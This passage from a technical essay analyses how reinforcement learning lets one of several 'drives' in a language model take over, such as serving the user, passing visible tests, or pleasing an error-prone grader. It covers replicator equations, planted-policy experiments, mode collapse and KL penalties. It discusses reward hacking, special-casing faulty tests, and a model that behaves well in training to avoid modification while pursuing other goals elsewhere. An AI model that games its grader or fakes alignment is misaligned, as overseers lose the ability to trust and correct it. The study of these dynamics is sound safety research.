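Under the proposition, such a ratio rises, but Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether it rises without limit. In the exact model, one more step shows that it does. The logit rates always sum to zero, so the logits' total is fixed. The losing drive's logit falls forever, so another must rise forever. It can't be the trailing drive's logit, because that drive's v never drops below c. The leader therefore ends up with all the weight, but slowly, as its lead over the trailing drive eventually grows in proportion to the square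 root of training time.

Ties matter because, if graders never made mistakes, serving the user and pleasing the grader would tie for the maximum reward. Under the proposition, training would then favour whichever drive had the larger weight when reinforcement learning began, which depends on pretraining and any earlier fine-tuning. If graders do make mistakes that a reward-seeker can exploit, the tie is broken and training favours the reward-seeker, even if its extra reward is tiny. But the reward-seeker must still overcome any lead that the drive to serve the user started with, which can take a long time.

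### The comparison with evolution

The theory of evolution has a well-known equation for the same kind of competition. In a population whose members follow different strategies, the replicator equation makes each strategy spread or shrink according to how its payoff compares with the population's average:

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The right-hand side is identical to the one for the mixture model, but here it gives the rate at which the weight changes, where before it gave the rate for the logit. A drive's lead now follows a much simpler rule:

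d/dt log(wᵢ/wⱼ) = rᵢ − rⱼ

How common the drives are no longer affects how fast one gains on another. In the worked example, the grader-pleasing drive gains on the test-passing drive from the start, at a rate of 0.1. The test-passing drive's share still grows for a while at the expense of the drive to serve the user, but it peaks at 40% instead of 72%. Two equally rewarded drives that start at a ratio of 5 to 1 stay at that ratio. If a less rewarded third drive died out, they would end up at about 83% and 17%.

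Among options with equal reward, a single winner emerges because of how the ordinary gradient acts on a softmax, not because of selection by reward alone. Barzdukas and colleagues note that a different training rule, the natural gradient, produces the replicator equation exactly. It corrects each step for how strongly the parameters affect the output probabilities.

The two rules also differ in how quickly a rare drive can recover. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by showing the same side of a coin as the opponent. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner could also forfeit, which always lost. It saw what every choice would have earned, which removed all sampling noise. The softmax policy gradient still adapted slowly when the opponent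 switched, because it had made tails rare and it strengthens rare choices slowly. Its losses relative to the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while those of Hedge, a method closely related to the replicator equation, stayed constant.

The same thing could happen if developers corrected their graders late in training. An intended drive that had become rare might then receive the most reward, but its logit would rise very slowly at first.

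Real training has to estimate its updates from samples, which is harder with an update closer to the replicator equation. To give a rare behaviour its full influence, the trainer must divide each update by the behaviour's probability, so something that appears once in a thousand answers counts a thousand times when it does appear. In the softmax policy gradient, the extra factor of wᵢ cancels this division. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that the replicator-style update keeps the division, which makes it noisier.

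### Why a plateau can look like a final winner

In the worked example, the test-passing drive governs more than 60% of behaviour from about time 40 to almost time 120. A researcher who measured the model several times in that period would reasonably conclude that training had produced a test-passer with some minor habits. That would describe the model accurately at the time, but it would be wrong about what further training would produce.

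The wait can be much longer if the best drive starts out rare. With just two drives whose rewards differ by 0.1, a better-paid drive that starts at 1% needs about 540 units of time to reach 50%. If it starts at 0.1%, it needs about 5,060. Under the replicator equation, the two times would be 46 and 69. (Time doesn't mean quite the same thing under the two rules, so the useful comparison is within each: a start ten times smaller makes the wait more than nine times as long under one rule and half as long again under the other.)

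Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) give an example in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Their learner applies the same update rule, in separate steps, to three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it gets close to always choosing the best action within 100 steps. When the first two probabilities are swapped, so that the best action starts at 0.01 and the second-best at 0.05, the learner moves towards the second-best action and stays there for more than 7,000 steps. At the start of this second run, the logit of the second-best action rises more than four times as fast as that of the best. By the time the bad action is rare, the second-best action dominates and its reward is only 0.1 below the best, so the updates that would move the learner away from it are small.

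Mei and colleagues also prove a general result that after t steps, the learner's shortfall from the maximum reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action ever falls to. If c is ten times smaller, the same bound takes a hundred times as many steps to reach. Their later paper, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, calls this sensitivity to the starting point the "softmax gravity well" and shows that it affects any attempt to maximise an average under a softmax.

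Learning can be even slower in tasks with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which the logit of the best action keeps falling throughout a long initial stage. This can't happen in the mixture model, where the drive with the highest reward is always above average, so its logit always rises. In a chain, the value of an early action depends on what the learner does afterwards, so the right first move can look bad until the learner has mastered the later ones. A survey, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), concludes that the method always reaches the best policy eventually but can take exponential time, or longer, even to get moderately close. These are worst cases designed to be difficult, but they show that a drive which has stopped changing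 has not necessarily won.

A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that the competition is over. It would help to know whether the model ever produces a different kind of answer that scores better, and whether such answers are becoming more common, even if they are still only one in several hundred.

### The same feedback in finished answers

The mathematics doesn't depend on calling the competitors drives. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to final results, such as different correct solutions to one problem. If pᵢ is the probability of result i and aᵢ is its advantage, they find

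d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

which is the mixture model's equation again. They describe a feedback loop. A result that is slightly more common appears in more samples, so it receives a larger total update and becomes more common still, which makes its next update larger too.

They demonstrate the loop on a grid with two destinations that earn the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The model reached both early in training, but then almost all of its attempts went to the destination with more paths, even though the experimenters had added a bonus for varied behaviour. The extra paths gave that destination a starting lead. A drive that leads to reward in many ways might get a similar lead over one that does so in only a few.

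Their account of the loop is too strong in places, however. They argue that the result with the largest pᵢaᵢ will pull away from all the others and then pass a point of no return, but in the worked example the test-passing drive starts with the largest value and still loses. They also say that collapse does not require unequal rewards, but if all the possible results earn exactly the same, every advantage is zero and the equation predicts no movement. Tied results diverge only while something worse is still in the mixture, or when random sampling disturbs the balance.

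Sinha and colleagues propose to remove the loop by dividing each result's reward by its current probability. They call this inverse probability scaling. The logits then change at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)

where zᵢ is the logit of result i and K is the number of results. The logit stops changing when pᵢ equals that result's share of the total reward. They prove that training always converges to this point, provided that no reward is negative and the total is above zero. If developers could apply the correction to the three drives in the worked example, the final weights would be about 29%, 33% and 38%.

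In practice, the probability of each result is unknown, so the trainer estimates it from the fraction of sampled answers in the group that gave that result. It also sets a minimum for that fraction, because dividing by a very small number would make training unstable. The researchers tested the method on a four-billion-parameter language model, using problems with many valid answers, and measured the share of those answers the trained model could find. The share rose from 16% with the standard method to 44% with the new one on problems about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from about 10% to 61% on logical expressions.

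These results show that changing the objective can preserve many answers, but the correction depends on how often each answer appears, not on the drives behind it. If serving the user and pleasing the grader lead to the same program, the correction treats that program as one answer and does not stop one drive from replacing the other. The frequencies may also be uninformative for long programs. If all 16 programs in a group are different, each has a frequency of one sixteenth, and dividing every reward by the same number does not change which program does best. Where the correction does work, it also preserves reward hacks, in proportion to the reward they receive. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that greater diversity can preserve undesirable behaviour if the reward function favours it.

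### Where real networks depart from the model

The most doubtful assumption is probably that the drives never change. A real model gets better at what it practises. While the test-passing drive governs most answers, the model may become more skilled at passing tests, raising that drive's reward from 0.7 to 0.85. The grader-pleasing drive, still at 0.8, would then no longer have the highest reward, and the proposition would predict its disappearance. Ordinary training could instead teach the model enough about its graders to increase the reward for pleasing them. In either case, the eventual winner depends on the order of events as well as on the starting rewards.

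A network also has no separate logit for each drive. In the mixture model, the logits' rates of change add up to zero, so one drive's logit can rise only if another's falls. Drives that share parts of a network could instead strengthen or weaken together, regardless of the reward each one produced.

The proof uses exact gradients, which account for every possible answer, however rare, but real training uses only samples. DeepSeek's recipe drew 512 answers at each step, so a drive with a weight of 0.001 would be missing from all of them in about 60% of steps. A drive with a weight of one in a hundred million would probably never appear in the run's 5.3 million answers, so it would have no influence, even though with exact gradients it would eventually win if it earned the most reward. Sampling also disturbs ties. If two drives are equally good on average but one happens to produce more of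 the passing answers in a batch, training strengthens that one. Over many batches, luck can create a lead that the feedback loop then enlarges.

Common training recipes alter the reward signal too. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation within each group, as DeepSeek does, gives some questions more influence than others, so training may not most favour the drive with the highest average score. Penalties for drifting from a reference model and bonuses for varied output can change where training ends up. Barzdukas and colleagues trained their Alice-and-Bob model with group-relative scoring of this kind and adjusted a small set of added parameters, so the proposition could indicate what might happen but not guarantee it.

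The last assumption is that the mixture has the same weights for every prompt. The reward rᵢ is an average over all the training tasks, so the mixture model excludes the possibility that a drive with no influence on coding tasks still controls behaviour in conversation.

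## What happens when drives are planted in a language model and it is trained further?

The mixture model predicts that the most rewarded drive will dominate, but it gives every drive its own adjustable weight, which real networks lack. Barzdukas and colleagues tested the prediction on real language models. They first planted competing policies by training a model to behave in two or more recognisable ways, then applied reinforcement learning on tasks where one policy received more reward than the rest. The model came to follow that policy almost exclusively, even in situations where it was useless.

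### Alice and Bob

The main experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, and a set of multiple-choice science questions. Every question came in two copies that differed only in the label at the top, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". One policy, Alice, answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B. A second policy, Bob, does the reverse. Each response starts with the policy's name, as in "I am Alice, the answer is [B]", and a refusal has a zero in the brackets.

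To plant the two policies, the researchers wrote Alice's and Bob's replies to 375 questions under each label and trained the model to imitate these 1,500 transcripts. Afterwards the model replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. When the researchers started its reply with "I am Alice", it answered under label A and refused under label B, and with Bob's name it did the opposite.

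The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the name. Across five runs, Alice's share rose to 1. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 that Gemma had scored before any of this training. Accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to 0 because the model now replied as Alice to everything, and Alice refuses questions labelled B. The model can't have forgotten the science, because the questions are the same under both labels. When the researchers trained on B instead, Bob took over and accuracy on A fell to 0.

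Reward alone does not explain the loss on B. During training on A, a model that always replies as Alice gets the same reward as one that replies as Alice only under label A. The network happened to learn the broader behaviour. Barzdukas and colleagues trained this model on one label at a time. If they had included both labels, a model that switched names to match the label would have received about twice as much reward as one that always used the same name.

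Accuracy on A rose by only about half, though it should have roughly doubled if Alice's share doubled. The researchers traced this to measuring accuracy at temperature zero, which exaggerates the share of whichever policy is slightly ahead. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, where the model samples words according to their probabilities, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

The paper describes how Alice's share was measured in two ways, once as read from the model's probabilities and once as a count of names in text generated at temperature zero. Such a count could reach 1 while Bob still had, say, a 30% chance on every question. But then accuracy at temperature 1 in the preliminary runs would have stopped well short of 0.60, so Alice's dominance seems to be real.

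### Twenty policies

Training with two policies and one label gave the model few options. A larger version of the experiment used six labels, A to F, and twenty policies, one for each possible set of three labels. Each policy answers under its three labels and refuses under the others. The policy ADF, for example, answers under A, D and F and refuses under B, C and E. After imitation training, the model's replies were spread across the policies, and no policy dominated.

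The researchers then trained the model on questions labelled A, D and F. Only the ADF policy answers all three. Nine of the other policies answer two of them, nine answer one, and BCE answers none. ADF's share rose to 1, accuracy on the three trained labels reached roughly 60%, and accuracy on the other three fell to 0.

A model could have scored as well as ADF by replying as ABC under label A, as CDE under D and as BEF under F, because the ten of the twenty policies that answer questions labelled A all earn the same reward there, and likewise for the other labels. ADF has an advantage only if strengthening a name under one label also strengthens it under the others. ADF's win is therefore evidence that the network's choice of name was largely shared across labels, as the mixture model assumes. Where one policy could do well everywhere in training, the network converged on it rather than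 using different policies under different labels.

Barzdukas and colleagues were concerned about a model that behaves well in training to avoid modification and pursues other goals elsewhere. Further training might help such a model recognise which tasks belong to training, and so make it more confident about misbehaving on the rest. Their own model reproduces only the outward pattern, without this reasoning. Training it on some tasks makes its behaviour worse on others that need the same skills.

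### Policies with a cutoff year

In a third experiment, the labels were years from 2024 to 2027, and the training data changed partway through. The three planted policies answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused any labelled later. In the imitation data, 80% of transcripts came from the 2024 policy, 15% from the 2025 policy and 5% from the 2026 policy.

| Stage | Leading policy | Its share |
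|---|---|---|
| After imitation training | Answers up to 2024 | 78% |
| After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions | Answers up to 2025 | 81% |
| After further reinforcement learning on 2026 questions | Answers up to 2026 | 96% |

The first round of reinforcement learning contained a tie, because the 2025 and 2026 policies both answer 2025 questions. The 2025 policy was three times as common as the 2026 policy in the imitation data, and at least four times as common by the end. This fits the prediction that training widens the lead of the stronger of two tied drives, though the change is small. Counting names at temperature zero would exaggerate it.

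The 2026 policy lost that round but kept enough probability to recover once the questions changed, so the 81% was an intermediate result. If the first round had gone on much longer, the 2026 policy might have been sampled too rarely for the second round to reinforce it.

Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout training. These questions were no harder than the others, but none of the planted policies answered them, so there was nothing for reward to reinforce. Developers who keep retraining a model on recent tasks could see a similar pattern, where each round fixes the previous year's failures but doesn't prevent the next year's.

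### Other models, tasks and markers

Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the Alice-and-Bob experiment with several changes to check that the result did not depend on one small model or on artificial labels.

| What changed | Model | Accuracy on trained questions | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Model only | Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
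| Model only | Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |
| A wrong answer in place of a refusal | Gemma 3 1B | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two real kinds of task, no labels | Gemma 3 4B | 17.2% → 34.3% | 36.5% → 0% |
| Language of reasoning in place of names | Gemma 4 E4B | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

The effect was as strong in the model with 27 billion parameters as in the small ones. In the version without refusals, the unhelpful policy gave the letter after the correct one. Accuracy stayed above zero in that version because the model sometimes misjudged which letter was correct, and the letter after it happened to be the right answer.

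In the version with real tasks, the researchers removed the labels and had Alice answer science questions and Bob answer reading-comprehension questions. Training on the reading questions reduced accuracy on the science questions to zero. The model could still tell the two kinds of question apart by their content, so this shows only that the result does not depend on an explicit label.

The last variation comes closest to a drive, because the model doesn't name the policy it is following. In one policy it reasons in English and answers under label A, and in the other it reasons in Chinese and answers under label B. The reward depended only on the final answer under label B. Before reinforcement learning, the model reasoned in Chinese about 40% of the time. Afterwards it did so 97% of the time under label B and 95% under label A, where reasoning in Chinese led it to refuse. It still reasoned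 in English occasionally and gave a few correct answers under label A.

This version was harder to build because the model did not easily learn a stable mixture of the two. Combining the changes was also difficult, so no single experiment has a large model, realistic tasks and policies without names all together.

### How ordinary training loses ways of solving a problem

A similar narrowing can appear even when nobody has planted the alternatives. Many problems have several correct solutions, and training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, gives the same reward for all of them. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of such problems, including colouring a graph, writing Python and combining ingredients under constraints. Their checker tests whether an answer is correct and identifies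 which solution it is, so a reworded answer does not count as a new one.

They measured variety as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions:

1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

where each q is one solution's share of the correct answers. The measure is 0 if the model always gives the same solution and 0.5 if it divides its answers equally between two. Unlike a simple count of different solutions, it does not rise merely because the model gets more answers right.

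Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on five kinds of problem with three training methods. The variety of the model's solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. The largest drop was in Python, where one method reduced the number of test problems the model solved in more than one way from 73 of 128 to 22.

Leading models already give a narrow range of answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved each of 128 hard graph-colouring problems eight times, but gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. On Python problems with several hundred acceptable results, about 500 attempts produced only one to four of them. The researchers could not compare this model with an earlier version of itself, so these results do not show that reinforcement learning caused the narrowness.

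A solution that stops appearing may still have some probability. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) uses "complete collapse" only for the limit in which one solution has all the probability, and "partial collapse" only for a smaller loss that crosses a threshold the researchers chose beforehand. By that standard, the fall from 73 to 22 shows that probability became much more concentrated, but not that the missing solutions have zero probability.

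In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) report a more drastic effect in experiments on mathematics. Accuracy rose for a while and then fell abruptly, with several training methods and two families of model. They argue that training concentrates each problem's answers on one strategy until the model lacks the variety it needs. When they prompted the models to use particular strategies, the alternatives had become harder to elicit, which suggests that training had changed more than the models' preferences among strategies.

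The evidence linking lost strategies to falling accuracy is weaker. Huang and colleagues could not track each strategy's share during training, so they used an index of how similarly the sampled answers shift the model's outputs. The index rose before accuracy fell, but it could also rise if the answers became more alike for another reason. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that variety usually shrank while accuracy held steady or improved, at least over eight passes through a few hundred problems.

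Both studies measure variety within a single problem. A model that used one method for every algebra problem and another for every geometry problem would score as fully collapsed on both measures. The small model of Krishnamurthy and colleagues behaved this way when it learned to match its arithmetic method to the puzzle. A model can therefore lose variety within each problem and still behave differently in different contexts.

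### What kept the alternatives alive

The most direct remedy was to keep training the model on solutions it had already found, so that it did not have to rediscover them. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one correct example of each solution and gave every example the same weight in training, however often the model had found that solution. In a model with half a billion parameters, the best version of this method nearly doubled both the effective number of solutions and the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct, compared with a standard method. Weighting the examples by how often the model had found each solution preserved less variety.

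Penalising drift from the original model worked less consistently. Averaged over three kinds of problem, using the penalty to keep as much variety as replay did lowered accuracy. On two of them, Python and ingredients, the original model was varied enough for the penalty to do better. Huang and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty of this kind cannot stop the model from concentrating on the best strategy if that strategy's extra reward is large enough relative to the penalty. Their theorem does not cover strategies that earn equal rewards.

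*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) redistributes the updates among correct responses so that these responses become more equally likely. D'Aliberti and colleagues compared replay with this method and several others, whose gains were mostly limited to particular kinds of problem.

Huang and colleagues had another AI suggest four strategies for each problem, then added a training term that strengthens whichever strategy is falling behind. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 56.7% on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% when trained with the best standard method. The suggestions alone brought no improvement on that test, so the balancing term seems to have mattered.

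All of these remedies except the drift penalty require telling the alternatives apart. A checker can do this for two colourings of a graph, but not for two drives that lead the model to write the same program.

### How training on one problem changes others

Alice took over under label B without a single training question from B, so updates must carry over from one problem to another. Huang and colleagues give a formula for the same effect between two attempts at one problem. When training reinforces attempt j, the log-probability of attempt i changes by approximately

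η Aⱼ (Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

where η is the step size, Aⱼ is the advantage of attempt j, and each U is the direction in parameter space that would make that attempt more likely. If the two directions are similar, rewarding one attempt strengthens the other. If they are opposed, it weakens the other. On a set of mathematics problems, attempts that used the same method strengthened each other much more than attempts that used different methods, whose effects on each other were weak or negative.

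Learning to solve some problems can also make a model less likely to produce correct solutions to others, as *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found. In that study, the model also tended to settle on one reasoning strategy across different problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that most updates in such training can no longer extend the range of problems a model can solve, but continue to sharpen its existing preferences.

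Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, isolates the effect of shared parameters in a simple mathematical model. It has N problems, each with two possible answers, and zᵢ measures how strongly the learner leans towards one answer on problem i. Each lean has a part of its own and a part common to all problems, so it changes at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² ⟨F⟩

Here F is the push that a problem gets from its own training signal, ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all problems, and λ is the strength of the common part. Adding problems weakens the individual term, since each problem comes up less often, but not the common term, which collects the signal from every problem.

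In Ding's set-up, the learner has no answer key, so it samples several answers to each problem and rewards the most common one. With few problems, each settles on its own initial majority answer, but with many, a small accidental bias in the part they share has time to grow until every problem gets the same answer. In one set of simulations, this began at around 536 problems, and accuracy fell from 80% to 50% even as the sampled answers came to agree almost perfectly.

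Ding then trained a small Transformer to compare sums of digits. A version designed to cancel any common push never collapsed, but nearly every run collapsed when Ding added the push back strongly enough. A bonus for keeping the two answers equally frequent stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but a different shared pattern, unrelated to the task, took over and accuracy still fell to chance.

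An answer key would correct much of this, because it penalises a common push wherever the push leads to a wrong answer, but it would not correct a push towards one of several right answers. Ding did not test a pretrained language model. Forecasts based on the network's state before training underestimated how often it would collapse.

General drives can be reinforced on every task, which is another reason to expect them to grow stronger than specific ones. But serving the user is as general a drive as pleasing the grader, so this alone does not favour reward-seeking over the intended drive.

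### How much carries over to drives

Alice and Bob suit the mixture model unusually well. One word near the start of the reply determines which policy the rest follows, so the network has something very close to a separate weight for each. No single word determines whether a reply follows a drive to please the grader.

The two policies also never give the same reply. On any question labelled A, Alice can earn the reward and Bob can't, so the gap in average reward is about 0.6. Real drives, by contrast, often lead to the same program, and the gap between them may come from a few badly scored tasks. In the mixture model with two drives, one drive takes over at a speed proportional to the gap, so the same change would take about sixty times as long with a gap of 0.01.

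Both policies were also complete before reinforcement learning began, so training only had to select between them. A real model may acquire drives through reinforcement learning itself.

The studies of ordinary training are somewhat less artificial, since nobody planted the solutions. They show that a language model can lose variety among options that earn exactly the same reward, as tied drives would. But ways of solving a problem, like formats, are not motives.

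The experiment with reasoning languages is the closest parallel. A model may think about its user on some attempts and about its grader on others, much as the planted model reasoned sometimes in English and sometimes in Chinese. If thinking about the grader came before high scores more often, training could strengthen it and spread it to tasks where it had never earned reward. But in the experiment, the language determined whether the model answered or refused, whereas thinking about the user and thinking about the grader may lead to the same program and so get the same score.

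## Under what conditions do several drives last?

The mixture model ends with a single drive partly because it assumes that one set of weights applies to every task, that training can move the model any distance from where it started, and that some drive has a steady advantage in reward. If one of these assumptions fails, several drives can last. Real training departs from all three, though often by too little to preserve a drive that earns less reward.

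### When each drive has its own situations

Suppose serving the user earns a reward of 0.9 in chat and 0.5 in code, while pleasing the grader earns 0.85 in chat and 0.8 in code. If half the tasks are of each kind, serving the user averages 0.7 and pleasing the grader averages 0.825, so a model with one set of weights ends up pleasing the grader everywhere. With separate weights for chat and code, it ends up serving the user in chat and pleasing the grader in code. Both drives last, but only one remains in each situation. If pleasing the grader earned 0.95 in chat, it would take over there too, so serving the user, the intended drive, lasts only if it earns at least as much as its rivals in some situation.

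A network doesn't start with separate weights for chat and code. It has to learn to treat them differently, and it may learn a blanket preference first. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, analyse this problem in a very small learner. In each round it sees a pair of numbers, either (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6), and picks action 1 or action 2. Its reward is the number in that position, so action 1 is right for the first pair and action 2 for the second. The learner gives each action a score

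sₐ = kₐzₐ + bₐ

where zₐ is the number shown for action a, and a softmax turns the two scores into probabilities. The k terms let the choice depend on the pair, while the b terms favour an action whichever pair appears. We can think of the pairs as chat and code, and of the actions as following one drive or another.

When the two pairs are equally common, their effects on the b terms cancel. Only the k terms grow, and the learner learns to choose the right action for each pair almost every time. When the first pair is more common, the b terms immediately start to favour action 1. The learner may then choose action 1 for both pairs for a long time, even though it would earn more by choosing according to the pair. Under the exact equations, it eventually learns the right choice for each pair as long as both keep appearing.

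The collapse can last a long time. Rearranging the equations shows that the learner's blanket preference can change up to 125 times as fast as its sensitivity to the pair. If four rounds in five show the first pair, the collapse lasts more than a trillion units of time. Chen and colleagues simulated this case for 800,000 updates, or 16,000 units of time, and the blanket preference was still overriding the rarer pair at the end.

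The factor of 125 is so large because the two pairs look so alike. If the learner saw (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, with the same rewards, the factor would be 5, and the learner would favour the right action for the rarer pair after about 140 units. Chat and code look very different to a language model, so a division between them should form easily. But a task with a sound test suite may look almost the same as a task with a faulty one, so a model is much less likely to learn to serve the user on the first and please the grader on the second.

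Many training recipes also use weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero. When Chen and colleagues added it, a learner trained on a 60:40 split still used the context. With a 70:30 or more uneven split, the learner came to strongly favour one action for both pairs, and further training would not have changed this.

A pretrained language model has big advantages over a learner with four parameters that start at zero. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' small model kept matching its method to the puzzle even when nine puzzles in ten suited the same method. But these advantages don't help if the second situation never appears in training. Alice took over under label B because training included no questions from B to correct the model.

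### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Suppose a trainer applied the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model directly to the mixture weights. Training would then maximise

w₁r₁ + … + w_Nr_N − β[w₁ log(w₁/w₁(0)) + … + w_N log(w_N/w_N(0))]

where wᵢ(0) is a drive's starting weight and β sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. At the best point, moving a little weight from one drive to another must leave the total unchanged, so rᵢ − β log(wᵢ/wᵢ(0)) has to be the same for every drive. Solving for the weights gives

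wᵢ ∝ wᵢ(0) exp(rᵢ/β)

For the coding model that started with weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the final weights depend heavily on β:

| β | Serve the user | Make visible tests pass | Please the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 27% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| 0.01 | under 0.001% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

A strong penalty preserves all three drives, mostly by preventing the model from learning much from its rewards. A weak penalty gives nearly the same result as no penalty.

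*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this kind of penalty avoids mode collapse, in the sense that every option with some probability at the start still has some at the optimum. The guarantee holds, but the remaining probability can be tiny. At β = 0.01, serving the user keeps a probability of about three in a hundred million, so a run as long as DeepSeek's would probably never sample it. Barzdukas and colleagues still saw one policy take over in an experiment at β = 0.04. With a reward gap of 0.6, a penalty of that strength lets the better policy's probability relative to the other's grow by a factor of about three million.

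A penalty helps most when drives earn the same reward. Without it, the stronger of two tied drives extends its lead. The penalty keeps them at their starting ratio because their exponential factors are equal and cancel. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the equivalent result for answers that a checker marks right or wrong. As β approaches zero, the ideal solution is the original model with its wrong answers removed and its right answers in their original proportions. If serving the user and pleasing the grader tied for the best reward in our example, they would end up at about 93% and 7%.

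Keeping the original proportions doesn't guarantee variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that common settings, including weak penalties and equal rewards for every right answer, tend to make the ideal solution itself concentrated on a few answers. According to the formula, if the original model gave one right answer a hundred times as often as another, the ideal solution does too. A drive that pretraining left very rare would also stay rare.

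Dymetman adds that a real network may be unable to reach the ideal solution. In his example, three of five possible answers are right. One candidate policy nearly preserves the original proportions among the right answers but gives a wrong answer 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second policy scores better on the penalised objective. Weakening the penalty can therefore produce collapse even among answers that earn equal reward. The abrupt falls in accuracy that Huang and colleagues observed also occurred in runs that used either of two kinds of penalty.

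Actual penalties apply to the model's outputs, not its drives, so they match the formula only if the drives always produce distinguishable outputs. Suppose the drive to serve the user starts at 95% and the drive to please the grader at 5%, and they lead to different programs on only one task in a hundred. On that task, a faulty test gives the grader-pleasing program a reward of 1 and the other program 0, so the drives' average rewards differ by 0.01.

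With β = 0.1, a penalty on the weights would hold the drive to please the grader to about 5.5%, while a penalty on the outputs would let it reach 99.9%. On the other 99 tasks, a model that switches drives still writes the same program, so the switch adds nothing to the output penalty. Both the extra reward and the penalty come from the hundredth task, where the reward gap is 1, and a β of 0.1 makes the penalty weak relative to that gap. The output penalty works better if the drives lead the model to write different reasoning before the same program, because the reasoning is part of the output.

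### When there is little left to gain

Training stops favouring any drive when they all earn the same reward, and it can approach this state as the model masters its tasks. At a pass rate of 99%, about 85% of groups of 16 programs contain no failure and so provide no pressure. Several drives could then last, and the strength of each would depend partly on the order in which the model had learned them.

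But the remaining pressure may be concentrated on the tasks that separate the drives. Once the model has solved the ordinary problems, many of its remaining failures may come from faulty tests, which reward special-casing. DeepSeek's method divides by the standard deviation, which gives a rare pass more weight. If one program in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is +3.87, compared with +1.73 for each passing program when four pass. DAPO, one of the training methods that Huang and colleagues analyse, accepts only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If many of the remaining mixed groups come from faulty tests, training under such a rule would mostly reinforce special-casing. It can do so only once a sampled program happens to contain a special case.

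A different update rule could make the pressure toward a single drive fade even when rewards stay unequal. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* considers an agent that gets a reward of 10 for eating pizza and 100 for wireheading, and starts out wireheading 99% of the time. Its average reward is 99.1, so under the ordinary rule wireheading always earns slightly more than average and keeps becoming more frequent as long as the agent still sometimes eats pizza. The proposed rule compares each reward with the network's prediction for that action. Once the network has learned to predict 10 and 100, its predictions match the rewards and the updates stop.

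Under that rule, a reward can supply only a finite amount of reinforcement. But the argument covers a simple setting in which the learner stores a separate value for each action. Group-relative training instead compares each answer with the others in its group, so an answer that is reliably better than the rest is reinforced every time, even after its score has become predictable.

### Drives that can be satisfied

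In the mixture model, drives compete to govern each answer, and a single drive governs the whole answer. But some drives can shape an answer together. For instance, any program that passes the visible tests satisfies a drive to make them pass. There are usually many such programs, and a drive to serve the user can favor the clearest one. Both drives then shape the same program, and neither reduces the other's reward. They conflict only if no program satisfies both, as when a test requires the program to report that 7 is not prime.

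Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that biological drives are generally closer to minimum standards than to quantities worth maximising. An organism must keep its temperature and acidity within limits or die, but an animal that is warm enough can turn to looking for food. A single reward cannot always represent such limits, although Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that a fixed formula could combine any number of needs into one reward.

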